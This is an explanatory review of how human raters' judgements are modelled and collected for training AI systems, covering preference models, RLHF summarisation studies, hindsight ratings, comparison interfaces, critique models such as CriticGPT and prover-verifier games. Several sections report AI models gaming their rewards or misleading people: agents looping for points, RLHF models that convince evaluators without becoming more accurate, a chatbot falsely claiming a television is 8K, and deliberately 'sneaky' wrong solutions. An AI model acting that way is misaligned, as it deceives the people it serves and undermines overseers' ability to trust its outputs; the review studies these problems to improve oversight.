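The problem is that comparisons between clips don't determine the constant added to every learned number. Suppose the numbers are all 1.5 too high, so a step towards the goal gets +1.5 and a step away gets −0.5. An agent can then earn 1 point every two steps by walking back and forth, so it has no reason to finish, which is the positive circuits problem again. If the numbers are only 0.5 too high, walking back and forth loses 1 point every two steps, and the agent goes to the goal.

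Knox and colleagues trained agents in 1,080 simulated runs. In 75 of them, treating the numbers as rewards led to different performance from choosing the action with the highest number. In 73 of those 75, they could predict which method would do better from whether the task was supposed to end and whether walking in a loop earned a positive total.

They found that it helped to include the steps after a task ends, which all earn nothing. This pushed the highest number in each state towards zero, but not all the way. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks, although their stated reason was that an ending gives the agent a clue about its goal.

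A program that followed the regret model generated all the answers in these experiments. The experiments show that partial-return algorithms can succeed if people judge by regret. This makes the explanation plausible, but it isn't new evidence about how people judge. The choice between the models also matters less for most language-model training, where each comparison is between single replies and the two interpretations lead to the same program.

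### Learning a policy without a reward function

If the learned numbers already show which action is best, the agent doesn't need to treat them as rewards. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) took this idea further and trained the policy directly on people's comparisons.

They used a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The best policy then gives better actions a higher probability, but doesn't put all of the probability on one action. In this setting:

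A\*(s, a) = α × log π\*(s, a)

A\*(s, a) is the advantage of action a compared with the best behaviour, π\*(s, a) is the best policy's probability of choosing it, and α sets the size of the bonus for variety. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages, so the researchers could replace regret with the policy's own probabilities. Leaving out the discount factor, the choice formula becomes:

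P(A preferred to B) = π(A)^α / (π(A)^α + π(B)^α)

Here π(A) is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in clip A. Suppose a person prefers A, and the policy gives the two actions in A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, so π(A) is 0.2. If the two actions in B have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, π(B) is 0.05. With α at 1, the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 80%. Training adjusts the policy to raise this probability, which makes the actions in A more likely relative to those in B.

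The method doesn't need a reward function or trial and error. Because the probabilities of all the actions in a state have to add up to 1, it also removes the arbitrary constant that can make an agent go round in circles.

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With one comparison for every two clips, it did better than the other methods in five of the six. When the robot learned from images, the results were closer, but training was 1.6 times faster than with a method that learned a reward function first. A program that compared regret gave the answers in these tests, so they fitted the method's assumption about how people choose.

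They also ran a smaller test on 100 or 500 real answers from an earlier project, comparing their method with one based on partial return and with Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer. The Preference Transformer uses another choice model, in which the reward for a step can depend on what happened before it and some steps count more than others.

| Simulated robot and data | Partial return | Preference Transformer | Contrastive Preference Learning |
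|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert behaviour | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replayed training data | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert behaviour | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replayed training data | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Higher scores are better, so the results were mixed. Hejna and colleagues suspected that their method did badly on the second dataset because the answers came from one person who followed rules planned in advance. They had also added a step for these tests, training a separate model to predict the person's answers and using it to label many more pairs. The table therefore gives only limited evidence about whether people judge by regret.

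*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the formula above to score whole clips, but also accepts comparisons of single states, on the grounds that they can be easier to collect. Christiano and colleagues had found that single frames were much less informative than clips, so comparing single states may not save people any time overall.

### Changing people's answers to fit the model

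Instead of finding a formula that describes people better, designers can try to get people to answer in the way the formula assumes. Christiano and colleagues had already done this informally through their instructions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested it in a series of experiments, most of them with the delivery van. They taught everyone the reward function and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three kinds of influence:

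1. Some people saw the partial return or the regret of each clip while they were choosing. The researchers didn't tell them to use it. A real system couldn't offer this help, because it doesn't know the reward function.
2. Others learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised with feedback. They then compared clips without seeing any numbers.
3. A third set of people only saw a different question. The control group's question was "Which path do you prefer?" The version for partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the one for regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

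The table gives the share of answers that matched each model, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers were trying to influence.

| Kind of influence | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Different question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

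Showing numbers on the screen and training people both had large effects, at least in the task used for training. Changing the question had a smaller effect, and only for partial return. Training in regret didn't carry over to a different task with a spaceship and new rewards. The researchers suspected fatigue, since people in this group found it harder to concentrate than those taught to calculate partial return. The control group's answers also already matched the regret model fairly well, which left less room to improve.

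The main finding from 2022 also held in the control groups. Regret matched more of their answers than partial return did in all four experiments, including the one with the spaceship. The evidence still comes from one research group, which used small grids and rewards that the participants had just learned.

The size of the effects is uncertain. The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten. Each person gave about 50 answers, and the statistical tests treated these as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also removed many participants for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the experiment on wording, so ordinary raters may respond differently.

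In most cases, the influenced answers also led to better reward functions. The main exception was the group trained in partial return on the delivery task. The partial-return model needs pairs in which one trip ended early, and the random clips in this experiment included too few of them. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 computed answers about such pairs. Getting people to follow a model therefore doesn't remove the model's weaknesses.

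### Does this change the preference itself?

Influencing people's answers may change the preference that the algorithm is supposed to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change only how people used their goals to compare clips, not the goals themselves. But when participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, those taught partial return averaged 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those taught regret. Many people in the first group were apparently giving answers they didn't fully agree with. The question they saw had also changed to which path had the highest score so far, so they were being asked for a calculation more than a preference.

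An answer like this can still be useful if the algorithm interprets it correctly. Someone who considers only immediate outcomes should choose the car that is about to hit the wall over the one that escapes with a scrape. An algorithm that accounts for this won't learn that crashing is acceptable, provided another clip shows the crash. The bigger risk is that people follow the rule only some of the time. After training on the delivery task, about a quarter of the answers still didn't match the intended model, and the algorithm has no way to identify them.

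These experiments can't show whether influencing people changes what they want, because the researchers gave participants their goals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite other research in which people changed their answers when they thought they were training an AI system, sometimes against their own judgement. They conclude that such answers are more like survey responses than measurements of a fixed preference. If that's right, asking "Which path do you prefer?" isn't neutral either, because each person has to decide what to compare.

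### Decisions and luck

It is less clear which model describes people best when luck is involved. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the delivery map by adding tunnels that moved the van to a random place. People could judge a clip by whether entering a tunnel was a good decision, as the regret model assumes, or by how much the van's prospects had improved by the end, including any luck. This second quantity, called the *change in expected return*, equals minus the regret when nothing is random.

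With the ordinary question, the change in expected return model matched 67.8% of answers and the regret model matched 65.9%. The difference was too small to show which is better, especially with only ten people. The researchers also asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to consider change in expected return, but this wording shifted their answers significantly towards the regret model.

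Marklund and Van Roy proposed a related model in 2024 that doesn't assume that people know how the task works or that they expect the best possible behaviour after the clip ends. This could matter for ordinary raters, who aren't usually taught the rules before they start. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left that model for future work.

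## How did experience with human raters change language-model training?

Developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a version of the method that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots. Paid raters compare pieces of text instead of video clips, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.

The teams that developed RLHF for language models seldom called their work with raters user studies. But they sometimes found that raters were judging something other than what the researchers wanted, and changed how they collected judgements.

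### Raters who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. The researchers collected up to 60,000 of these choices for each kind of text.

A model that only tries to please a reward model can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score:

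R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the original text, y is the summary and r is the reward model's score. The trained model writes the summary with probability π(y|x), and the model it started from does so with probability ρ(y|x). The penalty's weight, β, was 0.03 for Reddit posts. If training has made a summary 100 times more likely, the penalty is 0.03 × ln 100, or about 0.14. The penalty keeps the text close to ordinary language, but it doesn't correct for raters who prefer the wrong kind of ordinary text.

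Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Raters preferred an even simpler method, a program that always returned the first three sentences, over the trained model by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

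Raters had good reason to like copied text, because it is usually accurate. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. The researchers checked 30 of the model's Reddit summaries and 30 of its news summaries, and found that 26 and 29 were accurate. For a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figures were 8 and 19.

Accuracy doesn't easily explain why raters also preferred copies to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were mainly checking whether a summary was copied, because this is quick to do. They concluded that the raters had evaluated something different from the quality they wanted the model to learn. Two of the researchers chose the same Reddit summary out of four 61% of the time, but a researcher and a rater did so only 38% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 46%, which its appendix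 lists as the agreement between two raters.)

This was harder to notice because raters worked while the model was training, and their answers went into the reward model almost immediately. By the time a quality check identified a careless rater, the model might already have learned from that person's answers. An earlier version had asked for scores from 1 to 10, but these drifted as raters got used to the changing model. Similarly, the feedback people gave MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog depended on how the dog had behaved before.

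In a separate task, raters rewarded happy continuations of stories. A software bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model started writing fluent English text of the kind raters liked least. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. This happened while the researchers were asleep, and they later suggested letting any rater halt a training run, as Toyota's factory workers can stop the production line.

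### Closer contact with raters

A year later, an overlapping team at OpenAI tried again. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) changed how they worked with raters. They collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches, which left time to check the answers. They also stayed in close contact with the raters throughout the project.

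During paid training, new raters could see which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Afterward, they could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours, and some discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls. The researchers measured how often each rater agreed with their choices and dismissed the weakest raters.

The task also changed so that raters wrote down what they understood from each summary, without seeing the original post, before comparing the two. This revealed ambiguities that readers who already know the story can easily miss.

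| How often two people agreed (Reddit posts) | 2019, best of four | 2020, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 25% | 50% |
| Two researchers | 61% | 73% |
| A researcher and a rater | 38% | 77% |
| Two raters | 46% | 72% |

Agreeing on one of two summaries is easier than agreeing on one of four, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. In 2019, raters agreed with researchers much less often than researchers agreed with each other. In 2020, the two rates of agreement were about equal. The 77% comes from one set of comparisons that the researchers had labelled heavily, and Stiennon and colleagues estimated an average of 73% for all their training data.

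Raters preferred the summaries of a new model with 1.3 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. A version of the new model with 6.7 billion parameters reached about 70%, or 65% after an adjustment for its longer summaries.

These figures are well below the 2019 figure of 96%, even though the later summaries were almost certainly better. A high approval rate is weak evidence of quality if the raters are looking for the wrong thing.

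### Better rating or larger models?

Closer contact with raters was only one of several changes. Even the smaller of the new models was nearly twice the size of GPT-2, which had 774 million parameters. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by 1.1 points. The amount of feedback was probably not important, because the team collected about 65,000 comparisons, close to the earlier number.

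The new models also had a different starting point, since all of them had first learned from human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues tried this in 2019, and it cut the copying of whole sentences from Reddit posts from 71% to 6%. A drop in copying is therefore weak evidence that the new raters were better. The 2019 raters, however, preferred the copying model for 80% of posts.

In 2019, raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to a human-written summary 97% of the time. In 2020, simple copying did badly with raters on Reddit posts. A larger language model can't have caused this change, because the first three sentences of a post are the same whichever model the researchers use. Closer contact between researchers and raters probably changed how the raters judged. But the researchers had also removed many poor human-written summaries from the data, so the copied sentences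 were compared with better summaries.

Raters still preferred copying for news articles, giving the first three sentences an average score of 6.23 out of 7 and the human-written summaries 5.54. This time, the researchers checked a sample of 143 judgements and generally agreed with the raters. They looked most closely at the 20 cases with the largest gaps, where 13 of the human-written summaries left out a key point and 10 included information that wasn't in the article. Some of the disagreement over news in 2019 may therefore have come from flaws in the human-written summaries.

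It's also unclear which part of the new procedure helped. Removing answers from raters who agreed less with the researchers didn't improve the reward model, so the benefit probably didn't come from filtering out bad answers afterwards. Taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually paid for only one answer so that it could collect more comparisons.

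This case counts as a redesign because the team found a mismatch, changed how it worked with raters and had people judge the new models. OpenAI used the procedure for this project, which took thousands of hours of rater time. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters for OpenAI's later InstructGPT and GPT-4 models scored answers from 1 to 7 and ranked them. This shows that OpenAI kept using comparisons, but it doesn't show how much personal contact with raters OpenAI kept.

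### Approval without correctness

Closer contact with raters helps when they can recognise a good answer once someone has explained what to look for. It may not help when an answer looks right but is wrong. In that case, a model can earn a higher reward by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this by training models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. People then judged each model's outputs from before and after training. For the passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, with the model arguing for one of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to test each program.

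Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs after training, but the models were barely more accurate. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31% to 46% on programs. On the passages, it rose from 41% to 48% with one reward model and from 43% to 59%, worse than chance, with another. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, since evaluators earned more for correct judgements and spent at least as much time on outputs after training as before.

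The training may have been faulty. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they describe as major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they no longer found evidence for the original claims. Wen has defended the setup as realistic, according to a commenter in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online discussion of the critique.

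The evaluators made real mistakes regardless of any problems with the code, so the study still shows that people's approval can rise while a model gets no better. It's much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the experiments, and they don't dispute that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. It's therefore uncertain how large the problem is in normal training.

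### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Changing when people give approval can make it more reliable. Users normally rate a chatbot at the end of a conversation, before they know whether its advice was any good. They have to guess how things will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing raters a simulated outcome before they give their rating.

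Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one that has it is worth 1 to the customer, buying one that doesn't is worth −1, and leaving without buying is worth 0. The television on offer has a 10% chance of being 8K, but a chatbot says it is, and the customer becomes 90% sure that it is.

| What the chatbot does | Value the customer expects | Value according to the simulation |
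|---|---|---|
| Falsely says the television is 8K | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 |
| Tells the truth, and the customer leaves | 0 | 0 |

The lie gets a good rating at the end of the conversation but a bad one after the simulated outcome. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Even if it wrongly put the chance of 8K at 30%, the lie would still be worth −0.4, and the chatbot couldn't raise this number by sounding more confident. This works only if the simulation ignores what the chatbot told the customer. A biased simulation could still teach the chatbot to give bad advice, but it wouldn't reward the chatbot for changing what the customer believes.

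Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model from Meta, simulated all the customers, raters and outcomes used in training. Liang and colleagues separately checked how closely its judgements matched those of people. They trained several smaller models as shopping assistants, each on 10,000 comparisons. Some models learned from immediate ratings and others from ratings given after the outcome.

They then recruited 200 people online to test two of the assistants in ten shopping scenarios, with ten people using each assistant in each scenario. Participants had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature and the price before deciding whether to buy. They rated the assistant, and buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

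| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The value of the decision was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable option was $400 scored 0.8.

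Participants' first ratings of the two assistants were nearly the same, even though one assistant led them to much worse decisions. This supports the idea that immediate approval is a poor guide to whether advice is good. The results are less certain than they would usually be with this many participants, because the assistants' replies were prepared in advance for only ten scenarios. Still, the assistant trained with hindsight consistently led to better decisions and received higher second ratings across the scenarios.

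Hindsight is also easy to use in a shop, because the customer has one clear requirement and a single fact shows whether the product meets it. Advice about a career or an illness may take years to prove right or wrong, and a simulated outcome would be much more speculative. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complicated chains of consequences would need a more adaptable method.

The human study tested a finished design. It confirmed that people's ratings fall when they learn they made a bad purchase, but it didn't test whether real raters give better training feedback after seeing a simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues believed that existing chatbots of this kind, such as Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, learned from ratings of the conversation alone. They don't report that any developer has adopted their method.

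### Letting the model ask the questions

Ratings from many people show a developer what raters tend to like, but individual users often want different things. Users can write instructions for a chatbot, but this works only if they know what to ask for and can put it into words. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested whether it helps to have the model ask users questions instead.

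In one study, 388 people specified their preferences for one of three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or deciding which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a paragraph about what they wanted. Others spent five minutes answering questions from GPT-4, which either made up examples for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open-ended ones. For the article task, two more groups labelled existing articles.

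All participants then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had written earlier. Its score was the probability it assigned to the participant's actual answer. If it assigned an 80% probability to "yes", it scored 0.8 when the participant answered "yes" and 0.2 when they answered "no".

Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in all three tasks, although in the bread task the groups were too small to rule out chance. This fits Cakmak and Thomaz's earlier advice that robots should mainly ask yes-or-no questions. The other kinds of question were less consistent. Overall, model-written questions beat paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons of the final score, and in 7 of 10 when the score also took into account how quickly the predictions improved. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph,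 and often less so.

The email task shows why written instructions can fail. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". People may not know all their preferences until they see a case that brings them out. On average, GPT-4's predictions for this task were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information, though the difference could be due to chance.

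Questions could also influence what people want. Li and colleagues looked for this by comparing the final answers of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had written paragraphs, and found no general shift. With only 20 to 30 people for each combination of method and task, they could easily have missed a small shift.

This was another final test of a new method, which tailored GPT-4's predictions to one person at a time without retraining the model. The researchers don't describe any developer using the method to collect training data.

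### Comparing answers claim by claim

Raters who compare two long answers have to remember what both contain and work out where they differ. Shi and colleagues designed an interface called DxHF to help with this. A language model splits each sentence into claims with one piece of information each. For example, "The museum opens at nine and is free on Sundays" becomes "The museum opens at nine" and "The museum is free on Sundays". The interface shows the claims from both answers side by side, fades those that seem less relevant to the user's question, and draws lines between similar claims. Raters can still read the full answers.

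In the main study, 160 people each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary interface. They chose the correct answer 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, but took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. The gain in accuracy rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers left out people who were completely certain of their answers.

The study counted a participant's choice as correct if it matched the one recorded in a dataset from Anthropic, whose raters had compared complete answers. If someone using DxHF noticed an error that those raters had missed, the study would probably count that person as wrong. The result therefore shows that DxHF makes people's choices more consistent with other people's, which is useful, but it doesn't show that DxHF makes people better at finding the truth.

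The study also used only ten pairs of answers. The researchers had removed questions that needed specialist knowledge and pairs whose answers differed greatly in length, so the results may not apply to such comparisons. They wanted to help hurried raters as well as careful ones, but excluded people who spent less than ten seconds on a response.

In a second study, 36 people tried the full version of DxHF, a version without the lines and a version without the fading. They rated the full version the most useful. Their answers were also most accurate with it, at 66.7%, compared with 65.7% without the lines and about 63% without the fading. Each version received only 108 answers, so the full version led by one correct answer over the version without the lines and by about four over the version without the fading.

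One participant warned that analysing separate claims can distract from the overall impression of a text. Shi and colleagues agree that the interface is unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence. The interface also gives a language model some control over what raters notice, because the software selects which claims to fade. A mistake at this stage could affect thousands of comparisons in the same way, whereas careless raters tend to make different mistakes.

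Time is another obstacle. An extra 18 seconds per comparison adds up to 300 hours over 60,000 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues preferred more comparisons to more reliable ones, and other developers might reject a slower interface for the same reason.

*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) presents DxHF as a case study in how to design such tools, but doesn't describe a laboratory using it. In the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces that Shi and colleagues reproduce, raters see two complete answers and judge which is better.

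## What did tests on reviewers change in critique tools?

A critique tool is a model that points out flaws in another model's output to help a person judge it. It can miss real flaws or report ones that don't exist. A tool that lists more possible problems usually catches more real ones, but it also raises more false alarms.

Engineers measure this trade-off with *recall*, the share of real flaws that the tool finds, and *precision*, the share of its claims that are true. Suppose a program has four bugs. A critique that lists three of them plus three imaginary ones has 75% recall and 50% precision, while one that lists a single real bug and nothing else has 25% recall and 100% precision. Which critique is more useful depends on how easily the reader can recognise a false claim, so designers need to test their tools on people.

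### Finding flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a critique model at OpenAI by imitation. Raters wrote summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and a model learned to imitate them. The raters then critiqued the model's summaries, and the model learned to imitate those critiques too. Finally, the raters marked which of the model's critiques were helpful, so that the model could learn to predict their judgements. The training data for this task included about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of helpfulness.

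In the main experiment, raters listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model, with the most promising first, and could adopt any of them with a click. These raters found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. For summaries the model had written, the share in which raters found any flaw rose from 54% without critiques to 78% with them.

Raters could have produced longer lists by adopting false critiques. To check this, the researchers had some people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and then judge other people's critiques of those summaries.

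| Summaries with a deliberate flaw | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| How often raters found the deliberate flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Raters clearly caught more of the deliberate flaws with the model's help, but they still missed more than half. Precision hardly changed, but because raters wrote more critiques, the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

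The team first tested whether critiques helped raters compare summaries. Critiques written by people improved accuracy, but those written by the model gave only small improvements that could have been due to chance. The researchers then switched to flaw-finding because the effect was easier to measure. This limits how far the flaw-finding result applies to training, since raters who train chatbots usually compare answers.

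The team also tested how many critiques to show. Raters found an average of 0.74 flaws without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, so the main experiment used eight. Adding supporting quotations saved raters a little under a minute but didn't help them find more flaws. Highlighting phrases that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time. These tests changed what raters saw but not the model's training objective, which was still to imitate human critiques.

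### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't describe

The model could also estimate the probability that a summary had a flaw. Saunders and colleagues used this to test whether it could detect problems that it didn't describe in its critiques. They had it write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one:

- **By probability:** choose the summary that the model considers less likely to have a flaw.
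- **By critique:** have the model criticise both summaries, ask a person how serious each valid criticism is, and choose the summary with the less serious one.

Choosing by probability gave better summaries than choosing by critique, so the probability contains information that the critiques leave out. The gap didn't shrink as models got larger. The same was true of a logic puzzle, but critiques did better for addition and reading comprehension.

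Saunders and colleagues took the gap as a sign that models may have relevant knowledge they don't put into words. They also suggested a simpler explanation, that the model might recognise the writing style of people who often make mistakes and so predict a flaw without having found one. A reviewer can't check a probability alone against the text, so training a model to detect flaws is less useful if it can't explain them.

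### Why contractors added bugs to code

Two years later, another OpenAI team built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises computer code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They trained it with RLHF, using contractors' ratings of several critiques of the same code.

This depends on contractors being able to recognise a good critique. They might not understand an obscure claim about the code, or notice a serious bug that every critique had missed. The researchers therefore asked them to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critique model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. When the contractors rated critiques of the altered code, they already knew of at least one problem that a good critique should mention.

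Contractors agreed with each other less about critiques of unaltered code than of altered code. Critique models that learned only from unaltered code also did much worse, probably because inconsistent ratings led to a poor reward model. This is good evidence that researchers should consider how hard critiques are to judge when they collect training data. But GPT-4 replaced the human raters in the comparison of models, so nobody has confirmed the size of the benefit with people.

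The team then compared CriticGPT with human reviewers on two kinds of bugs. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. On inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, though some also lacked knowledge of particular libraries.

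The inserted bugs resemble CriticGPT's training data more than they resemble ordinary mistakes. The natural bugs came from answers in which a contractor had already found a problem, so they leave out the mistakes that reviewers usually miss.

A third test looked for such mistakes in answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT had picked out the answers in the first group as suspicious, so better reviewing doesn't explain the whole difference. Some reviewers may also have accepted false criticisms. Still, the test suggests that a critique model can help people decide which approved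 answers to check again.

### Choosing between missed bugs and false alarms

CriticGPT's reinforcement learning made it cautious, so its critiques were precise but left out some real bugs. McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure that lets designers choose longer or shorter critiques without retraining the model:

1. Make the model start a critique by quoting part of the code, and generate four versions.
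2. Keep the two versions with the highest reward-model scores.
3. Make the model quote another part of the code and add a comment, again generating four versions of each critique.
4. Repeat until there have been four rounds, which produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
5. Choose the critique with the highest value of *reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages*.

Longer critiques get a bonus of λ for each passage they quote. Suppose a short critique has two quoted passages and a score of 1.0, while a longer one has five and a score of 0.4. If λ is 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9. If λ is 0.3, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. A higher λ therefore favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms and trivial complaints.

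McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting, train a model on each set and compare the results, which was too expensive. They assumed that if reviewers caught more bugs, their ratings would lead to better models, but noted that this could be wrong if critiques give all the reviewers the same new bias.

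Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started from its critique and could edit it. Many deleted some of its comments, but few added their own. These teams' critiques were much more thorough than those of people working alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. The teams raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT but more than people alone. No setting of CriticGPT was as precise as the teams at the same level of thoroughness, so the people mainly contributed by removing bad comments.

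### What developers wanted from a code reviewer

By late 2025, OpenAI had an automated code reviewer in everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explained that AI systems were producing more code than people could check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025), who also worked on CriticGPT, said that the tool reviewed every proposed code change inside the company and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The tool worked much better when it could look through the whole code base instead of only the changed lines. Everyday use also revealed problems that fixed tests had missed.

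The designers chose precision over recall because false alarms would have reduced developers' trust, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account. People's response to false alarms thus determined a setting that the CriticGPT study had left open. Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the tool's comments. This is better evidence of usefulness than positive reactions, but neither measures how many bugs the tool missed. Trębacz also warned that developers could come to rely on it too much.

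*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's reviewer is a counterexample if "scalable oversight protocols" includes any tool that helps people check AI-written work, but not if it covers only formal procedures such as debate.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

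Developers can train a model to produce work that is easier to check, instead of giving reviewers a critique. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with school maths problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its explanations became long and eventually almost unreadable. People with 45 seconds to check each solution made more mistakes as this training went on.

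The researchers then trained the model, which they called the *prover*, to convince a much smaller model called the *verifier*. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it should write correct, convincing solutions, and in the "sneaky" role it should write incorrect, convincing ones.

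The reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. If V′ is positive, the prover gains V′ when the solution fits its role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and loses V′ when it doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the prover loses 1 point. For example, a helpful solution that scores 0.8 above average earns +0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong. The next verifier learns to notice errors from the sneaky solutions, which makes it harder for the prover to succeed with a style that merely looks convincing.

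The verifier is a simulated human, so the researchers tested whether solutions it could check were also easier for people to check. In the main study, 75 people made almost 16,000 judgements, each within 45 seconds. They judged helpful solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately than those from earlier rounds. By the end of training, the solutions were as easy to check as those from the starting model, and more of them were correct. But the prover still solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for correct answers, a difference the researchers called a "legibility tax".

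The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. People judged sneaky solutions from later rounds less accurately, but this result came from a pilot study in which ten people judged the rounds in order over about a month. They may have become tired or careless by the later rounds. For the main study, Kirchner and colleagues assigned solutions at random and limited each person to four hours. The pilot therefore improved the study's design but did not change the training method.

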